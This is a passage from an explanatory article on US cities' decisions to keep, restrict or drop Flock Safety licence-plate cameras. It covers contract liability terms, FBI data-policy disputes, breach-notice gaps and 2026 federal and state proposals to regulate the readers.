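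Many departments don't collect the data needed to determine whether the cameras help solve crimes. The police in Norfolk, Newport News and Virginia Beach told a campaigner that they do not track how they use Flock data in criminal cases, according to the Royal Examiner. Fort Collins requires officers to record Flock alerts in their case reports, so it could eventually compare cases with and without them. Without such records, officials can easily exaggerate the cameras' benefits. Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, credited the cameras with helping to solve a woman's murder, but Engadget reported that they had not helped and that police had arrested nobody.

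In its training material, Flock suggests telling councils that one recovered car can be worth more than a camera costs in a year. Fort Collins pays $48,000 a year for 15 cameras, or $3,200 each. Most cars are worth more than that, but a recovery offsets the camera's cost only if police would not have recovered the car without it.

Some officials outside the police agree that the cameras have benefits. Austin ended its Flock contract in June 2025, and its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said in May 2026 that the technology could have helped police catch three suspects in a citywide shooting spree more quickly. The cameras would provide the same benefits with stronger security, such as a password on the Condors' maintenance pages.

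### How cities decided

The California cities of Oakland and Richmond kept Flock, citing public safety, according to Local News Matters. Oakland's council voted in December 2025 to expand its network, and Richmond's voted 4–3 to extend its contract.

Nearby Berkeley was more cautious. It already had 52 plate readers, and its police wanted to add 16 Condors, drones, investigative software and video from private cameras, all from Flock. In a letter dated March 18, 2026, included in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the city's civilian oversight board asked the council to delay its vote and demand nine changes to the contract. It warned that if the city bought everything from one company, a security failure there could affect every system at once. The board mentioned the cameras left open to the internet, but it wrote much more about outside agencies, including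 federal ones, that had searched California data without permission.

On May 7 the Berkeley City Council considered a two-year renewal for up to $330,000, with an option to double both the term and the price, according to its *Annotated Agenda* (2026). It voted 5–4 to extend the plate reader contract for only one year, for $200,000, Local News Matters reported. The cameras and drones went to open bidding, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). This gave the police time to make their case and the city another chance to negotiate before relying on Flock for more of its work.

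Dayton, Ohio, and Evanston, Illinois, covered their Flock cameras with garbage bags. Engadget reported that both cities wanted to stop using Flock but were unsure whether removing the cameras would break their contracts. It did not link either city's decision to a security flaw. In Evanston, concern about immigration enforcement was probably a bigger factor, because an Illinois state audit had found in August 2025 that Flock broke state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection search the state's plate data.

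Covering a camera with a bag is also more reliable than asking Flock to turn it off. According to the Berkeley board, police in Eugene, Oregon, ordered a camera shut down and later learned from a resident that Flock had reactivated it.

Denver's council unanimously opposed extending the city's Flock contract in 2025, but Mayor Mike Johnston extended it. One of the main complaints was immigration enforcement, after the ACLU of Colorado obtained logs showing more than 1,400 searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and hired Axon, which already supplied police body cameras. Axios reported that the new arrangement has rules on how long the city keeps data and what it shares with federal authorities. Those rules address the complaints about surveillance, but they would not stop somebody from hacking a camera. Neither Axios nor Engadget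 reported that Denver had chosen Axon for better security.

#### Why others left

Mountain View, California, had the clearest security reason for ending its contract with Flock. Its police chief switched off all 30 cameras on February 2, 2026, after discovering that outside agencies had been searching their data without permission, and said he had lost confidence in the company. The council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later. The mayor cited community trust and residents' feedback, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). Unapproved access by other agencies, rather than hacking, drove the decision, as it did in Pflugerville and Boston.

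Chandler, Arizona, stopped using 40 cameras in August after a routine audit found use of the system that police could not explain, the first such finding in three years, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock’s Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). Charlottesville, Virginia, was worried about how other governments might use its data, according to Charlottesville Tomorrow's *Charlottesville police end use of AI-powered license plate readers*. Cville Country's *Flock CEO includes Charlottesville, Staunton in email blaming activists* reported that the city's police chief, Michael Kochis, saw no need for further debate once the community and council had decided.

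Virginia had the largest wave of local departures from Flock. Cardinal News' *At least a dozen Virginia localities have pulled away from Flock* (2026) counted at least 12 between July and early September, roughly one for every twelve of the 139 Virginia agencies that used Flock in 2025, according to state police figures. Roanoke's council voted to leave after officials acknowledged that dozens of cameras were at the wrong addresses, and Christiansburg's later voted 6–0 to do the same amid concerns about tracking and data sharing, according to Cardinal News' *Flock cameras ditched in Christiansburg and Giles County as opposition grows* (2026).

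Police in Lynchburg switched off their 15 plate readers on August 19 to listen to residents. The Lynchburg Police Department (2026) said at the time that the cameras had helped it recover stolen vehicles, find missing people and catch violent offenders, and that it had found no misuse. The council nevertheless voted unanimously to end the contract, which three of its members had voted for in 2023.

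None of these cities gave cost as its main reason, and none blamed the flaws inside the plate readers. But residents could now use the flaws as another argument. In January 2026, one resident of Alexandria, Virginia, asked the city to cancel its contract, citing both the attacks that require physical access and the video feeds left open to the internet. Ten minutes after reading the complaint, the mayor asked a police sergeant for a response the council could share with the public. Alexandria had used the system for two years before its new mayor began asking how many cameras the city had and who could get their data.

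### Who is answerable when a leased camera leaks

Flock owns the cameras and controls their software, but its customers own the data and have to answer to residents for it. The contract decides how much of the cost of a leak a city can recover from the company. Berkeley's oversight board read Flock's proposed master agreement and found several terms that protect the company:

| Subject | Proposed term | Change the board wanted |
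|---|---|---|
| Damages | Flock's total liability is limited to the previous 12 months' fees | A higher limit for data breaches and unauthorised access |
| Leaving | The city must prove a serious breach of contract, and Flock gets 30 days to fix it | A right to leave on reasonable notice |
| New functions | Flock can make upgrades without the city's consent | Written consent for changes to data access or sharing |
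| Penalties | None for unauthorised access | Minimum fines outside the general limit |

The board estimated a year's fees at $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme. In a leaked memo, Berkeley's city attorney warned of $30 million to $60 million in potential liability, according to a campaign site's summary of KQED's *Berkeley Extends Surveillance Contract With Flock Safety but Rejects Major Expansion*. If that is right, even the lowest estimate is 375 times the most Flock would owe under the limit for one programme. The memo concerned California's data-sharing law, and a video leak might cost less, but the city would still pay most of any large claim.

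The upgrade clause might give Flock a legal defence for turning on a sharing function, but nobody has shown that the company relied on it, so the board went too far in calling it the mechanism that allowed outside searches in Mountain View. The board's criticism of the termination terms is stronger. Flock could end the agreement if a scandal in Berkeley threatened the company's reputation, but Berkeley had no matching right if Flock broke the law.

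Cities can negotiate better terms, at least before they sign. Oakland approved its contract only after significant amendments, and Dunwoody's new agreement requires Flock to report breaches.

#### The FBI's data policy

The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data could hold Flock to stricter standards, but it is disputed whether the policy covers the cameras. According to Have I Been Flocked, the policy requires certified encryption for data kept outside a secure location and fixes for serious vulnerabilities within 15 days. It also requires wireless access points to have a login for administrators and to be placed where strangers can't tamper with them. A plate reader on a roadside pole that creates its own Wi-Fi network would have trouble meeting these rules.

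In September 2025 Flock's head of cybersecurity, Robert Otten, signed an addendum with Story County, Iowa, promising to follow the policy. Van Pelt, who wrote the article, had complained about how the county paid for Flock, and the state's Department of Public Safety had looked into the complaint. He argues that Otten either handled criminal justice data on insecure devices or made a false statement to the government.

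Flock's cloud compares plates with lists from the FBI, which are more clearly criminal justice data than a photograph of a passing car. Flock could argue that the policy covers those lists and the servers that handle them, but not a camera that only takes pictures. Van Pelt answers that the policy covers whole systems, including the devices that connect to them. FBI and state auditors have the power to inspect Flock, and either could decide which reading is right. Day-to-day oversight falls to the local police department, which usually has much less technical expertise than Flock.

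#### Breach notices

If Flock images leaked, state data breach laws would often not require anyone to tell the people in them. Every state has such a law, but most apply when somebody obtains a person's name together with a sensitive identifier, such as a Social Security number. California's law includes plate reader data among these identifiers, but still requires a name. Flock's records normally contain a plate and no name, and a video of a playground contains neither. The laws also generally require a supplier to tell the owner of the data, who must then tell the public. In a Flock leak, the owner would usually be the police department, so residents would depend on its willingness to disclose the leak, as they did in Florida.

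### Bills in Congress and state measures

No federal law deals specifically with how police use plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement* (2026). Wyden and Krishnamoorthi had asked the FTC to use existing consumer law against Flock. In 2026, members of both parties proposed new rules.

In May, the one-sentence *Amendment Offered by Mr. Perry of Pennsylvania* (Perry, 2026) proposed that anyone who receives federal highway money "may not use automated license plate readers for any purpose other than tolling". Every state receives highway money, so the amendment would have come close to banning police use nationwide. A House committee rejected it on May 21, according to Demand Progress' *Rick Larsen Helps Sink Bipartisan Ban on Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026).

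Two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act on September 16, the day 404 Media and WIRED published their analysis of the stolen camera. The bill would use highway funding to push states to restrict Flock's cameras and other plate readers, according to Constantin. It is unclear whether it would require any particular security measures. Limits on searches alone would not stop cameras from sharing one key.

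Several other proposals came within a few months:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9800, July 21 | Burchett (Republican) | Ban federal use of plate readers and federal spending on them |
| Flock-Off Act, September 2 | Massie (Republican) | Cut off federal money for plate readers and biometric cameras |
| FLAFO Act, September 24 | Steube (Republican) | Require federal agencies to get a warrant, with exceptions |
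| Stop Flock Abuse Act, September 30 | Hawley (Republican) | Limit searches, storage and sharing, and require encryption |
| Ban Flock Act, October 2 | Sanders (independent), Merkley and Ocasio-Cortez (Democrats) | Ban federal use and withhold federal funding from states and cities that use the cameras |

Senator Josh Hawley's bill has the clearest security terms. It would require data to be encrypted and, except in active investigations, deleted after 10 days. Officers would need written approval before each search, and supervisors would carry out regular audits, according to *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026). The bill would also apply to Flock's competitors, so a city couldn't avoid it by switching to Axon.

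A rule requiring encryption would achieve little unless it also specified where manufacturers may keep the keys. Requiring written approval would have made the searches in Louisville and Palos Heights harder, because a federal agent with a borrowed password would also have needed a supervisor's consent.

Hawley would also keep driver data out of public records and bar outside vendors from accessing it. The vendor rule might end the use of overseas annotators. The records rule would prevent another release of millions of license plates, but it could also stop people from learning that an officer had been tracking them.

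The Ban Flock Act would instead let Americans sue the federal government if its use of plate readers violated their rights, as Cox reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage* (2026). That would not help someone whose picture leaked from a town's camera, because the claim would be against the federal government rather than Flock. Having fewer cameras would still reduce the data that anyone could steal. Chad Marlow of the ACLU welcomed the interest from both parties but told Smalley that only a ban would fully protect people.

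On November 10, Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) counted at least nine pending or expected federal proposals. None appears to have become law by early December. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

States have moved faster, but mostly on data sharing and spending. Virginia has banned police from sharing license plate data outside the state, and California already had a similar rule. The EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) reports that on August 28, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before The Texas Tribune published an investigation of a state agency that had spent at least $30 million on a surveillance network. Abbott's order covers state agencies, so city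 police departments can apparently still buy the cameras with their own money. California's requirement for "reasonable security" remains the most direct state rule on protecting the data, but it leaves courts to decide what is reasonable.
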